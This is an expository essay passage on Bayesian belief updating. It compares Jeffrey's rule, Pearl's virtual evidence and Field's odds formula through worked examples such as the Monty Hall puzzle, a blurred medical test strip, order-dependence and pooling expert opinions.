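A better objection is that we calculated E from the merchant's reaction. She had no credence in E before she looked, and the figures 0.357 and 0.054 come from the 0.25 and 0.05 that they are supposed to explain. If a drug had given her the same new credences, we would have constructed the same E. The actual pattern of light may also favour the colours in different proportions. Suppose that violet cloth by candlelight produces this look half as often as green cloth does, and that the figure for blue is unchanged. Conditioning on the look would then have given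 violet a credence of about 0.33. In that case the merchant misjudged what she saw when she lowered violet to 0.05, and we could not detect her mistake from E.

Gyenis is right that something definite prompts a change like Alice's, but an event constructed afterwards only records that change. People can use a certain observation to guide or correct their credences only if its probability given each hypothesis does not come from the new credences.

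### Two certain events, two answers

In the Monty Hall puzzle, named after the host of an American game show, we can write down the rival candidates for the event, which nobody can do in the merchant's case. A car is behind one of three doors, each equally likely, and goats are behind the other two. You pick door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 to reveal a goat and offers to let you switch to door 2.

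You are now certain that the car is not behind door 3. Conditioning on that leaves doors 1 and 2 with probability 1/2 each, so there seems to be no reason to switch. But you are equally certain that the host opened door 3. Suppose that he always opens a door that you did not pick and that has a goat behind it, tossing a coin if there are two. Then he opens door 3 with probability 1/2 if the car is behind door 1, with probability 1 if it is behind door 2, and never if it is behind door 3. Conditioning on his action gives

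P(door 2 | he opened door 3) = (1/3 × 1) / (1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1) = 2/3.

Switching doubles your chance of winning the car.

Given those habits, 2/3 is the right answer. "Not door 3" leaves out part of what you have learned, just as "red" does for someone who has clearly seen a heart. Jeffrey's rigidity condition fails for "not door 3", because the probability of door 1 given that claim has dropped from 1/2 to 1/3.

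Diaconis and Zabell's theorem doesn't help us choose between the answers. For a player who ends up with 1/2, 1/2 and 0, it yields an event with probabilities 1, 1 and 0 given the three doors, which is "not door 3". For a player with 1/3, 2/3 and 0, it yields one with probabilities 1/2, 1 and 0, which is "the host opened door 3". It even yields an event for a player who moves to 9/10 for door 1 and 1/10 for door 2. That event can't be the host opening door 3 under the rules, because it would have to be nine times as probable with the car behind door 1 as with the car behind door 2, and the host opens door 3 with probability 1 when the car is behind door 2.

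So the defence of certain evidence is right to insist that a message's arrival is a different thing to condition on from its content. But conditioning on the arrival takes more information. Let p be the probability that the host opens door 3 when the car is behind door 1. The probability of door 2 is then 1/(1 + p). It is 1/2 if he always prefers door 3 when he has the choice, and 1 if he always avoids it. A player with no view about the host's habits is certain of the event and still cannot calculate the answer. (She can at least tell that switching never makes her worse off.)

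### When the smaller space is good enough

In *Updating Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern call the list of three car positions the "naive space". Their "sophisticated space" also records what the host would do in each case. They distinguish their question from that of Diaconis and Zabell, who asked whether a given change could come from conditioning in some larger space. Grünwald and Halpern start from a fixed larger space, which describes how the messages come about, and ask when an agent can ignore it.

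An agent often has good reason to work in the smaller space. The probabilities in the larger space may be unknown, and the agent may realize it needs that space only after a surprising message arrives. Even the smaller space can be enormous. If a computer is tracking which of 100 people have a disease, there are 2^100 possible combinations, or more than 10^30, and the larger space must also include how the reports came to be made.

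The condition they examine comes from statistics, where it goes by the name "coarsening at random". Suppose that a message narrows the possibilities to a set U, and that the message is always true. Conditioning on U in the smaller space gives the right answer exactly when the message is equally probable in every world in U:

P(message U | w) = P(message U | w′), for all w and w′ in U that have positive probability.

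This follows from Bayes' theorem, which makes the correct new credence in each world proportional to the old credence times the probability of the message in that world. If that probability is the same in every world in U, it cancels, and the result is ordinary conditioning on U.

Suppose the contestant in the Monty Hall puzzle has picked door 1. The host is certain to say "not door 3" if the car is behind door 2, so conditioning on the content of that message is correct only if he is also certain to say it when the car is behind door 1. By the same reasoning, he would have to be certain to say "not door 2" when the car is behind door 1, but he can open only one door. Conditioning on the content is therefore wrong for at least one of the two messages, whatever the host's habits are. Grünwald and Halpern prove more generally that if there are two possible messages and each has some chance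 of coming, conditioning on the content is wrong for at least one of them unless the probability that both are true is 0 or 1.

With three messages, the condition can hold in some cases where the messages overlap. For example, it holds if exactly two of the three are true in every world and whoever reports picks each true one with probability 1/2. But it holds for every possible protocol only when the messages never overlap, so that exactly one is true in any world.

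Grünwald and Halpern conclude that coarsening at random "applies rather rarely". They mean that few combinations of worlds and messages allow it, and they did not count how often such combinations arise in practice. They acknowledge that combinations that do allow it are common in statistical work on missing data and survival times. They describe one process that always satisfies the condition, in which a sensor is chosen independently of the state of the world and each sensor's possible readings form a partition. For example, a doctor who tosses a coin to decide between two accurate tests can condition on the result alone. She cannot do so if she orders the second test only for patients who look ill, because anyone who knows how she chooses also learns something from her choice of test.

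Gill, van der Laan and Robins proved that any frequencies of messages are compatible with the condition, so the messages alone can never show that it fails. They summed this up as "CAR is everything", where CAR stands for coarsening at random, the name of the condition. Grünwald and Halpern reply that "sometimes CAR is nothing", because keeping the condition may require an agent to give probability 0 to worlds she considered possible.

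For Jeffrey's rule, they show that the answer in the smaller space is right exactly when a generalised form of the condition holds. Applying Bayes' theorem inside each member of the partition gives two requirements. The new probabilities of the members must be the ones the message supports in the larger space, and within each member, the message must be equally probable in every world. For example, the message may be more probable if the cloth is green than if it is violet, but for green cloth it must be equally probable whether or not the cloth will sell.

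The merchant assumed this when she kept her old chances of sale. But suppose her supplier is twice as likely to show a piece by candlelight if it will not sell, whatever its colour. Then seeing the cloth by candlelight is itself evidence against a sale. The chance of a sale drops from 0.4 to 0.25 for green and blue, and from 0.8 to about 0.67 for violet. With the same new credences in the colours, her credence in a sale should be about 0.27, not 0.42. Her mistake would be to ignore how the observation came about, as the player does by conditioning on "not door 3".

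### Agents that can mistake their own evidence

Grünwald and Halpern assume that the agent registers each message correctly. Some philosophers have dropped that assumption too. In *Updating for Externalists*, Gallow (2018) considers the view that a person's total evidence need not determine what that evidence is. On his account, her disposition to learn may misfire, so that she updates on a proposition other than her actual evidence. In *Updating Without Evidence*, Isaacs and Russell (2022) go further and take no evidence as given. They ask which plan for forming credences has the highest expected accuracy, allowing for the mistakes the agent expects to make in carrying it out.

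They start with the plan of being certain of every truth. No rule would be more accurate if one could follow it, but someone who tries will often end up certain of a falsehood. In their main model, the agent in effect guesses which state the world is in and adopts the credences she planned for that state. The best plan assigns to each guess the credences she would get by conditioning on having made that guess.

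One of their cases is a clock with an unmarked dial and a single pointer. Every position is equally likely beforehand. A person who glances at the clock is equally likely to guess the true position or either of its neighbours, so her best plan is to divide her credence equally among the position she guesses and the two beside it. This amounts to conditioning on a set of three positions, but only because the three guesses are equally likely. If she were right half the time and off by one position a quarter of the time in each direction, her best credences would be 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Conditioning on a set of positions could not produce those from equal starting credences, and her situation would be much like the merchant's.

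In another case, you are waiting in a café for an old friend. The next person through the door is equally likely to be your friend or a stranger who looks similar. You always recognise your friend, but half the time you mistake the stranger for her. The best plan is to have a credence of 2/3 that it is your friend when it is, and to be certain that it is a stranger when it is not. If you feel that you recognise her, you end up at 2/3, because two-thirds of such cases involve your friend. It may seem more natural to plan to be certain when it is your friend and to stay at 1/2 when it is not, but you would then be certain of a falsehood whenever you mistook the stranger for her.

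The natural plan has an expected squared error of about 0.31 on the single claim that it is your friend, while the best plan has about 0.17. Ignoring the door and staying at 1/2 gives 0.25, so the natural plan is worse than not looking.

Isaacs and Russell also work out when the best plan in this model is to condition on the true member of a partition. First, the agent's guess must always fall in the same member as the true state. Second, within each member, the probability of any given guess must be the same in every state. This second requirement has the same form as coarsening at random, with guesses in place of messages. They consider both requirements unrealistic in general.

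Someone who thinks a certain observation lies behind every uncertain one will say that the guess is that hidden observation. Isaacs and Russell reply that their model covers the agent's credences about the clock or the café and does not specify what she should believe about her own guess. She may have no opinion about the guess, and she need not actually make one. They call it a "mere calculation aid", and a sceptic might say much the same of the event reconstructed from the merchant's credences.

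They also give a case that involves no guess. A man's brother is a finalist in a music competition, and if he wins, he has a 90% chance of a place at a famous music school. The man is so emotionally involved that his credence that his brother will get the place can only be 0, 1/2 or 1. If the brother wins, a credence of 1 does best under squared error, with an expected error of 0.1 against 0.25 for 1/2. Under the logarithmic score, 1/2 does best, because the penalty for being certain of a falsehood is unlimited. Neither option is conditioning, which would have given 0.9.

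Schwarz, in *Isaacs and Russell on updating without evidence*, accepts that real agents are never perfectly sensitive to any interesting aspect of the world, but he objects to both parts of this account. He sees no reason why every available plan should involve the same guess. He also distinguishes having imperfect sensors, which is no sign of irrationality, from being unable to hold the credence that the evidence supports. By that standard, the man should have a credence of 0.9, whichever of his three options is the least bad. The objection seems right to me about the music competition, but it does not affect the café case, where the person's only limitation is in telling two faces apart.

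Schwarz's own proposal combines elements of the dispute's two original positions. An agent with an imperfect thermometer should use Jeffrey's rule over hypotheses about the temperature and become certain of none of them. To determine the new probabilities, he adds "imaginary" propositions to the agent's credences, and each state of the sensor makes the agent certain of one of them. The agent therefore does condition on a certain proposition, but that proposition is a deliberate fiction. Unlike the event reconstructed from the merchant's reaction, it is already among the propositions the agent has credences in before the reading comes in.

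## A blurred test strip, read once and read twice

Judea Pearl's method of virtual evidence uses an invented event, much like Schwarz's imaginary propositions. The user says how many times more probable her experience would be on one hypothesis than on another, without having to describe what she saw, and then conditions as if she had learned an event with that likelihood ratio. Computer scientists often use the name soft evidence for the input to Jeffrey's rule, which is the new probabilities themselves, though some confusingly use it for both kinds of input. Jacobs (2018), in *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind*, feeds the same figure into both methods and gets answers that differ by a factor of about four.

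### Twelve per cent or three

In Jacobs's example, 1% of people have a disease. A test for it comes out positive for 90% of those who have the disease and 5% of those who don't. Jacobs imagines someone reading the result in the dark. In our version, the result is a line on a blurred paper strip, and the nurse who reads it is 80% sure that it is positive. How probable is it that the patient has the disease?

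Of 10,000 people, 100 have the disease, and 90 of them test positive. Of the 9,900 healthy people, 495 test positive. So 90 of the 585 people with positive strips (15.4%) have the disease, as do 10 of the 9,415 with negative strips (0.1%).

Jeffrey's rule treats 80% as the nurse's new credence that the strip is positive, and uses it to weight these two percentages:

(0.80 × 15.4%) + (0.20 × 0.1%) = 12.3%.

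Virtual evidence treats 80% as a likelihood ratio of 80:20. On this reading, a positive strip would look the way this one does four times as often as a negative strip would. Suppose the rates are 80% and 20%, although only their ratio matters. Then 468 of the 585 positive strips would look like this, and so would 1,883 of the 9,415 negative ones. Of those 2,351 strips, 72 + 2 = 74 belong to people with the disease:

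74 / 2,351 = 3.1%.

Before the nurse looked, the odds that the strip was positive were 585 to 9,415, or about 1 to 16. Virtual evidence multiplies them by 4, which makes them about 1 to 4. This leaves her only 20% confident that the strip is positive, whereas Jeffrey's rule makes her 80% confident. Both methods then average the 15.4% and 0.1% chances of disease, using her new credences as weights. The gap is wide for more common diseases too. If 10% of people had the disease, Jeffrey's rule would give 54% and virtual evidence 26%.

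We can convert either method's input into the other's. Raising a credence from 5.85% to 80% multiplies the odds by about 64, so a nurse who enters a likelihood ratio of 64 as virtual evidence gets Jeffrey's 12.3%. Likewise, a nurse who enters 19.9% as soft evidence gets Pearl's 3.1%. Jacobs credits these translations to Chan and Darwiche, who wrote in 2005 that the two methods differ in how a person specifies the evidence. Pearl's method takes only the strength of the evidence, while Jeffrey's takes its effect on the person's beliefs, which depends on both that strength and what she believed before.

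### What the nurse took into account

Suppose that the strip is so blurred that the nurse can't see anything, and she reports "fifty-fifty". Treated as virtual evidence, her report is a likelihood ratio of 1, and the probability of disease stays at 1%. Treated as soft evidence, it raises that probability almost eightfold, to 7.7%, even though the strip was illegible. Jeffrey's rule leaves her beliefs unchanged only if she reports 5.85%, her prior credence in a positive result. Jacobs notes that you learn nothing from a uniform likelihood under Pearl's method, or from what you already expected under Jeffrey's, and he thinks that both properties make sense.

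The two methods agree if the nurse thought beforehand that the strip was equally likely to be positive or negative, because multiplying even odds by 4 gives a credence of 80%. If the starting odds are close to even, the choice of method may make little difference. In an example from *Normalized Probabilistic Semantics is Not Associative* (Di Lavore, Román and Széles, 2025), a third of people have an illness, and the test is positive for 75% of them and for half of the healthy, so a positive result has a starting probability of 58%. If an unclear result counts as 75% positive, virtual evidence gives a 38.5% (5/13) probability of illness, and Jeffrey's rule gives 37.1% (13/35).

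Di Lavore and colleagues trace the difference between Pearl's method and Jeffrey's rule to when each rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Pearl's method multiplies everything together and rescales once at the end, whereas Jeffrey's rule rescales separately for a positive and a negative result, then averages. Rescaling early also changes the answer to the Monty Hall puzzle from 2/3 to 1/2, which they interpret as the answer if the host is forced to open that particular door.

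Jacobs suggests using Jeffrey's rule to correct one's beliefs to fit a surprising new state of affairs and Pearl's method to improve them with additional evidence, though he admits that this is vague. I think it is more useful to ask what the nurse had already taken into account when she reached 80%. If she looked only at the line on the strip, the figure describes the strength of the evidence, and she still has to factor in the base rate. If she knew how rare positive strips are and allowed for it, the figure is her final credence, and multiplying it by the base rate would count that rate twice. Jacobs cites the labels "nothing else considered" and "all things considered" for these two readings.

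Jeffrey's rule is also right when 80% is the known share of positive strips in a batch. If a tray holds 1,000 strips, 800 of them positive, and the positive and negative strips are each typical of their kind, about 12.3% of the 1,000 come from people with the disease. Jacobs notes that counting cases seems to support Jeffrey's rule for this reason. He also mentions systems of several software agents whose designers want one agent's probability for a shared variable to replace another's, which Jeffrey's rule does.

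Neither method works if the nurse's 80% is based partly on the patient's fever. The fever is itself evidence of the disease, so the probability of disease given a positive strip is no longer 15.4%, and rigidity fails. Virtual evidence similarly requires that the strip's appearance depend on the disease only through the test result. A clinic that receives only the figure "80%", from a nurse or a chat system, therefore needs to know what evidence it was based on.

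### What a margin of error means

Scientists' measurements are ambiguous in the same way. Suppose a student drops a ball from one metre, stops a watch at 0.43 seconds and writes "give or take 0.03". She may mean that, given this reading, the true time probably lies within about 0.03 seconds of 0.43, or that readings scatter by about 0.03 seconds around the true time. *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators* (Munk, Mead and Wood, 2022) recommends taking such statements literally, using Jeffrey's rule for the first and virtual evidence for the second. It reserves a third method, distributional evidence, for cases where the stated spread describes how the measured quantity itself varies, as when a shaky apparatus drops the ball from slightly different heights and an exact clock records many falls.

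They ran three computer experiments to measure how much harm a misreading does. In each, they stipulated that the statement was of the first kind, so Jeffrey's rule was correct by construction.

The first experiment concerned an unknown quantity with a bell-shaped prior. In one setting, the prior had a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the report was 2, give or take 1. The formulas give an estimate of about 1.92 under Jeffrey's rule but only 1.48 under virtual evidence, because virtual evidence weighs the report against the prior, while Jeffrey's rule assumes the report already takes the prior into account. In the other setting, the prior was ten times as wide as the stated error, and the estimates were 1.98 and 1.96, respectively. Like the even odds in the unclear test, a very wide prior carries little information, so the two methods give similar results.

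In the second experiment, the student used the falling ball to estimate the acceleration due to gravity. Jeffrey's rule and virtual evidence gave similar results, and both left the true value of about 9.81 metres per second squared well within the plausible range. Distributional evidence nearly ruled out the true value, because it treated one uncertain reading like a long series of exact ones. The third experiment simulated seven passes of a planet in front of the star Kepler-90, each with an error of 20 minutes. The three methods agreed on most features of the orbit, but Jeffrey's rule gave a markedly different period.

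Munk and colleagues suspect that physicists often use virtual evidence, which generally takes less computation, where Jeffrey's rule would be correct. Their experiments cannot confirm this suspicion because the correct answer was stipulated in advance. A margin of error that comes from testing an instrument usually describes how its readings scatter around known values, and Munk and colleagues themselves recommend virtual evidence for that kind of statement.

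Munk and colleagues also prove that Jeffrey's rule can conflict with the model it updates. On average, a reading cannot leave the student more uncertain about the time than before. The ball example seems to fail this test. According to the paper, the model's predictions of the time had a variance of 0.0007 before the reading, or a standard deviation of about 0.026 seconds, while the student's remaining uncertainty is 0.03 seconds. They report that the example passes, but their check uses 0.003 instead of 0.03.

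### Two reports in either order

So far, the nurse has updated once. With two updates, Jeffrey's rule can give different results depending on which comes first. *Radical Probabilism* illustrates this with two claims, A and B, that tend to be true together. There is a 30% chance that both are true, a 30% chance that neither is, and a 20% chance of each of the two mixed cases.

Suppose a first report raises B from 50% to 60%. Jeffrey's rule changes the four cases to 36% for both, 24% for B alone, 16% for A alone and 24% for neither. This also raises A to 52%, because A tends to go with B. A second report then raises A to 60%. The table shows the results of taking these two steps, of taking them in reverse order, and of treating each report as a likelihood ratio of 3:2, which moves a claim from 50% to 60%.

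| | Start | B to 60%, then A to 60% | A to 60%, then B to 60% | Ratio of 3:2 for each, in either order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 30% | 41.5% | 41.5% | 42.9% |
| A alone | 20% | 18.5% | 20% | 19.0% |
| B alone | 20% | 20% | 18.5% | 19.0% |
| Neither | 30% | 20% | 20% | 19.0% |
| **Total for A** | **50%** | **60%** | **61.5%** | **61.9%** |
| **Total for B** | **50%** | **61.5%** | **60%** | **61.9%** |

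Under Jeffrey's rule, whichever claim comes last ends at exactly 60%. Updating with likelihood ratios gives the same result in either order because it multiplies the probability of each of the four cases by two numbers, and the order of multiplication doesn't matter.

We can compare the steps using the Bayes factor, which is the new odds divided by the old odds. Raising A from 50% to 60% takes a Bayes factor of 1.5. If A has already reached 52%, raising it to 60% takes a factor of only about 1.38. So the report about A counts as weaker evidence when it comes second, even though it puts A at 60% both times.

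Wagner reports in *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey's Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability* that Carnap pointed out to Jeffrey, in letters in the late 1950s, that the new probability reflects old evidence as well as new. Wagner argues that people who worry about the order combine two principles. He accepts the first, that learning the same things in a different order should lead to the same beliefs. But he calls the second, that learning the same thing means ending up with the same new probability, "profoundly mistaken".

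Diaconis and Zabell had shown that if one keeps the new probabilities fixed, the order of the updates makes no difference exactly when updating on either partition leaves the probabilities of the other unchanged. In the example, the report about B moved the probability of A from 50% to 52%, so the condition fails.

### Field's number and Garber's second glance

If the new probability is the wrong way to record what an experience taught someone, something else has to take its place. In 1978 the philosopher Hartry Field proposed a number that belongs to the experience itself. Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025), in *Jeffrey Pooling*, present his proposal in a simple form, for a claim E and a number β that measures how strongly the experience favours it. The person first works out her new credence in E:

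P′(E) = β × P(E) / (β × P(E) + P(not E)).

This multiplies the odds on E by β. She then adjusts her other beliefs by Jeffrey's rule. For the blurred strip, β is 4, so her credence that the strip is positive rises to 19.9% and her credence in disease rises to 3.1%. Field's method is formally the same as virtual evidence, and it appeared ten years before Pearl's 1988 book. Field proved that two such updates give the same result in either order.

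Field took the number (he used its logarithm) to measure the direct effect of a stimulus on the senses. Daniel Garber objected in 1980 that the same stimulus would then have the same effect every time, so you could become as certain as you like by looking at it repeatedly. If you start with even odds on a claim and each look multiplies them by 4, three looks raise the odds to 4, then 16, then 64, and your credence to 80%, then 94%, then 98.5%.

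The nurse starts from lower odds, but the same thing happens to her.

| Looks at the strip | Odds multiplied by | Credence that the strip is positive | Probability of disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5.9% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 4 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| 2 | 16 | 49.9% | 7.7% |
| 3 | 64 | 79.9% | 12.3% |
| 10 | about 1 million | over 99.99% | 15.4% |

After three looks, she has almost reached the answer Jeffrey's rule gave after one. This is a coincidence of the numbers, but it roughly shows how much evidence "80% positive" would have to represent if it were her final credence.

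Garber's objection refutes the idea that a stimulus has a fixed Bayes factor, but it doesn't refute the formula, because the second look need not have a Bayes factor of 4. The factor for the second look is the probability that a positive strip would look positive again, divided by the probability that a negative strip would, given that the strip looked positive the first time. If the blur is in the ink, the strip will look the same the second time whatever the result is, so the ratio is 1 and the nurse should stay at 19.9%. If a positive strip would look positive again 90% of the time and a negative one 80% of the time, the ratio is 9/8, and she should move to about 22%. She should multiply her odds by 4 each time only if the errors in each look are independent, as with separate photographs taken by a noisy camera. In that case, the figures in the table are correct, and she should be nearly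 certain after ten looks.

Jeffrey's rule has the opposite problem with repetition. If the nurse looks a second time and reports 80% again, nothing changes, because 80% is already her credence. This is appropriate if she has only looked again at the same smudge. But if the second 80% comes from a new photograph, considered on its own, then entering it as her new credence ignores the evidence that photograph adds.

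### What stays the same when the order changes

Wagner regrets that Garber's example led philosophers to neglect Field's formula, which he thinks is sound once we drop the claim about stimuli. The Bayes factors can represent what a person learned from new evidence alone, however she arrived at them.

He proved a theorem to support this. Suppose two people start with the same credences. One updates on a partition E and then on a partition F, and the other updates on F first. If their updates on E have the same Bayes factors, and their updates on F do too, they will end up with the same credences. This is because, as in the table for A and B, the final credence in each combination of a member of E and a member of F is proportional to its starting credence times one factor for each member.

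The converse also holds if, for any two members of one partition, some member of the other is compatible with each of them. In that case, if the two people end up with the same credences, their Bayes factors must have been the same. Reading one strip twice shows why the condition is necessary. Both updates are on the same partition, positive or negative, and neither result is compatible with both members. Factors of 4 and then 16 give the same final credences as 8 and then 8, so you can't work out from those credences what each look contributed.

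Jeffrey himself made a mistake about this. In a paper from 1988, he tried to simplify Field's proposal by using the ratio of new to old probability in place of the ratio of new to old odds. Wagner goes through Jeffrey's own example. It has two partitions, E and F, with two members each, and these are the starting credences:

| | F1 | F2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **E1** | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| **E2** | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
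| **Total** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Moving E1 and E2 to 1/2 each changes F1 to 19/42 and F2 to 23/42. Moving F1 and F2 back to 1/2 each then multiplies their probabilities by 21/19 and 21/23. Jeffrey proposed that someone who takes the steps in the other order should use the same multipliers. But F1 and F2 start at 1/2 each, and multiplying them by 21/19 and 21/23 gives numbers that add up to 441/437, slightly more than 1, so they cannot be the probabilities of F1 and F2.

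Such a multiplier implicitly limits the credences it can apply to. A probability of 0.6 can't be doubled, for example, though its odds can. When Jeffrey noticed the problem, he rescaled the numbers so that they add up to 1. The two orders then agree again, but the multipliers change to 23/21 and 19/21. Their ratio is still 23 to 19, which is the Bayes factor. Jeffrey never discussed the mistake in print. Wagner finds it ironic that Jeffrey already had the right version in a paper he wrote with Michael Hendrickson at about the same time.

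### Whether order-dependence is a defect

The philosopher Marc Lange argued in 2000 that Jeffrey's rule is not defective for depending on the order of updates, because reversing the numbers does not reverse the experiences behind them. In the case of A and B, an experience that takes A from 50% to 60% is stronger than one that takes it from 52% to 60%. The two sequences therefore contain different experiences and, unsurprisingly, lead to different beliefs.

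Lisa Cassell replied in *Commutativity, Normativity, and Holism* (2020) that this rescues the rule but creates another problem. When someone conditions, the input is the proposition she learned, and she can reorder such propositions freely. If Lange is right, the inputs to Jeffrey's rule are different, because they mix the new evidence with what the person already believed. Cassell concludes that the rule is defective either way, because either the order of its inputs affects the result or it has the wrong kind of input.

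Lange's point clears the person who uses the rule. She has broken no rule of reasoning by ending up at 60% for A in one history and 61.5% in another, provided that her experiences really differed. Cassell's complaint matters more when somebody else has to use the inputs. A clinic can't take a stack of final credences from different nurses, shuffle them and enter them one at a time, but it can do this with likelihood ratios from independent readings. (Jonathan Weisberg has raised a further problem, about later evidence that undermines trust in an experience, which Bayes factors do not remove.)

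If the aim is to describe how people think, sensitivity to order may even be an advantage. Jacobs asks readers what they picture when they hear first that Alice is pregnant and then that Bob visits her, and what they picture when they hear the two sentences in the reverse order.

### Two experts and one artefact

Likelihood ratios make it easy to combine reports from several people. In an example from *Radical Probabilism*, you own an ancient artefact and wonder whether aliens made it. A metallurgist runs tests that you don't understand and tells you that the results would be four times as probable if the metal came from Earth. An anthropologist studies the style and thinks a human origin is half as likely as an alien one, which you take as a likelihood ratio of 1:2. Multiplying the ratios gives 2:1 in favour of Earth. If your odds were 3:1 for Earth before the reports, they are now 6:1.

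You didn't need an opinion about metallurgy or ancient art, but you did have to assume that the two reports are independent given the artefact's origin. That is, if you already knew where it came from, knowing one expert's findings wouldn't help you predict the other's. Demski admits that this idea is a little murky for virtual evidence, since the reports are not among the events you have opinions about, but he follows Pearl in thinking that people can still judge independence more easily than rigidity. The assumption would fail if the anthropologist had read the metallurgist's report first, or if two nurses had read the same smudge and each reported 4:1. The reports must also be independent of the evidence behind your prior.

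The form of the question you ask an expert matters too. The metallurgist probably knows little about where such artefacts come from, so it makes sense to ask her only for a likelihood ratio. Her prior can still affect that ratio, because to say how probable the results are for "metal from Earth", she has to judge which of Earth's metals the object is likely to contain. The anthropologist's prior may be better than yours. Demski suggests that you could adopt the anthropologist's final credence and then multiply by the metallurgist's ratio. This treats the anthropologist's report as soft evidence and the metallurgist's as virtual evidence, but you would lose anything you knew that the anthropologist did not.

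Experts often publish only their final probabilities. Pettigrew and Weisberg imagine that you are 40% confident that a candidate will win an election and then read a columnist who says 80%. You consider the columnist your equal on the subject. Ideally, you would condition on the fact that the columnist holds this opinion, but you may never have thought about how much weight to give such opinions. In that case, you pick a formula for combining the two probabilities and then adjust your other beliefs by Jeffrey's rule.

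Splitting the difference gives 60%. Pettigrew and Weisberg show that the result then depends on the order in which you read your columnists. In their example, a second columnist gives 60% to another candidate, whose chances you link to the first candidate's. If you split the difference each time, your final credence in the second candidate is about 59% if you read that column last and 63% if you read it first.

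Multiplying the odds avoids this. Your 40% is odds of 2:3, the columnist's 80% is 4:1, and the product is 8:3, or about 73%. Pettigrew and Weisberg prove that this is the only formula that makes the order irrelevant in all cases, among those that meet four conditions:

- the combined credence rises with your own when the other person is at 50%;
- small changes in your credence never produce sudden jumps in the result;
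- two people who are both at 50% stay there;
- swapping the two people's credences makes no difference.

Their formula is the same as Field's. You can think of your eyes as another person, with a naive opinion of 80% that the strip is positive, and combine that opinion with your own.

The formula treats the columnist's 80% as if it were a likelihood ratio of 4:1, which is risky if you and the columnist share background information. Suppose two doctors both know that 1% of people have the disease and know nothing else about the patient. Their odds are 1:99 each. Multiplying these odds counts the base rate twice and gives 1:9,801, or a probability of about 0.01%, although neither doctor has any evidence that the patient is unusually healthy. The doctors would avoid the problem by exchanging likelihood ratios, which here are both 1. Pettigrew and Weisberg claim only that multiplying is the formula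 to use when their conditions are reasonable and the order shouldn't matter.

### Trust and probability

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation bears on a hypothesis. In *Learning with Confidence*, Richardson (2025) studies a different kind of confidence, which is how seriously to take an observation when changing one's beliefs. He distinguishes this trust from the probability of the observed claim and from the statistical reliability of its source, though reliability should help determine trust. If a source you distrust tells you something you already believe, your trust in the report is low but your credence in the claim is high.

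If the nurse has no trust in a strip, she ignores it, and the probability of disease stays at 1%. But if she enters a probability of zero that the strip is positive, she is treating it as certainly negative, and the probability of disease falls to 0.1%.

Full trust is the other extreme, where repeating the same update has no further effect. Richardson counts both conditioning and Jeffrey's rule as full-trust updates. The nurse who sets her credence at 80% is uncertain about the strip, but she fully accepts the 80% figure. In his terms, Jeffrey's rule handles uncertain observations, which is different from handling uncertainty about an observation.

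For trust between the extremes, he describes a simple rule that mixes the old credences with those that conditioning would give. If the nurse trusts a "positive" reading to degree 0.8, the probability of disease becomes

(0.2 × 1%) + (0.8 × 15.4%) = 12.5%.

A second, independent reading would take her 80% of the remaining way, bringing her total trust to 0.96. Counting one reading as two therefore causes the same problem here as in Garber's case. Richardson sees a version of this problem when neural networks are trained. Each pass over an example nudges the network further towards it, so the number of copies in the data acts as a measure of trust in that example. Often nobody intended this, which is one reason to remove duplicates.

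The effect of a given degree of trust also depends on the updating rule. In Glenn Shafer's theory of evidence, which Richardson discusses as another case of learning with partial trust, a degree of support of 0.8 for "positive" works like a likelihood ratio of 5:1 when the starting beliefs are ordinary probabilities. The probability of disease would then be 3.7%, against 12.5% under the mixing rule. Both rules ignore the strip when trust is 0 and condition on a positive result when it is 1, but they disagree everywhere in between. So even if a nurse explains that her 80% is a degree of trust, the clinic still needs to know which rule to apply.

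## A hidden lamp and a soldier's radio message

Looking at the strip changed the nurse's probability that it was positive, but not the nurse's probability of disease given a positive result. Some experiences should change conditional probabilities too.

Suppose the merchant inspects another cloth in a supplier's back room, where a screen hides the lamp. Her credence that the cloth is red starts at 0.30. The cloth looks red, so her credence rises to 0.80. Then she walks round the screen and sees that the lamp is red. Any cloth looks red under a red lamp, so she has lost her reason for the increase and should go back to 0.30, but she can't if she made the increase by Jeffrey's rule.

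### Why the discovery comes too late

Let R be the claim that the cloth is red and L the claim that the lamp is red. Before she looks, the merchant has a credence of 0.05 in L and thinks it is independent of R, since a supplier's choice of lamp has nothing to do with the dye. After looking, she updates by Jeffrey's rule over "red" and "not red".

1. By rigidity, Q(L | R) = P(L | R) = 0.05 and Q(L | not R) = P(L | not R) = 0.05, so L is still independent of R.
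2. Independence runs both ways, so Q(R | L) = Q(R) = 0.80.

When she sees the lamp and conditions on L, her credence in R stays at 0.80.

This proof comes from Weisberg's *Commutativity or Holism?* (2009), which uses a jellybean instead of cloth. Philosophers call a discovery like the lamp undermining evidence, because it removes the support an experience gave to a claim without counting against the claim itself. A label reading "navy" is different, since it would have counted against R even if the merchant had never looked at the cloth. Jeffrey's rule can handle the label but not the lamp. *Updating, undermining, and perceptual learning* (Miller 2016) points out that encouraging news causes the same problem. If the merchant learned that she had taken a drug that sharpens colour vision, her credence in R ought to rise above 0.80, but under Jeffrey's rule it would not.

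### Order or background

Weisberg turns the proof into a dilemma. Many philosophers accept holism, the view that what an experience supports always depends on background beliefs. Many also think that the order in which someone learns things should not affect her final beliefs. Weisberg needs only a weak version of the second idea. He grants that it matters whether a traffic light looks red then green or green then red. But when you are judging the weather, it should not matter whether you see or hear the rain first, and it should not matter whether the merchant notices the cloth or the lamp first.

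Her look at the cloth raised the odds on R from 3:7 to 4:1, a Bayes factor of about 9.3. If she had seen the lamp first, the same look should have had a factor of 1, since she would have expected any cloth to look red. But Wagner's theorem implies that Jeffrey updates on colour and lamp can lead to the same credences in either order only if the look has the same factor in both. If the factor is always 9.3, her credence in R ends at 0.80 even when she already knew about the lamp. If the factor depends on what she knew, her credence ends at 0.30 when she sees the lamp first and 0.80 when she sees the cloth first.

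One way out is Jeffrey's view that experience simply causes the new credences and that nobody can judge them reasonable or unreasonable. Weisberg replies that someone who smells strawberries and becomes more confident in Marxism is surely doing something wrong. The view also abandons holism, which says that background beliefs ought to affect how a person responds to experience.

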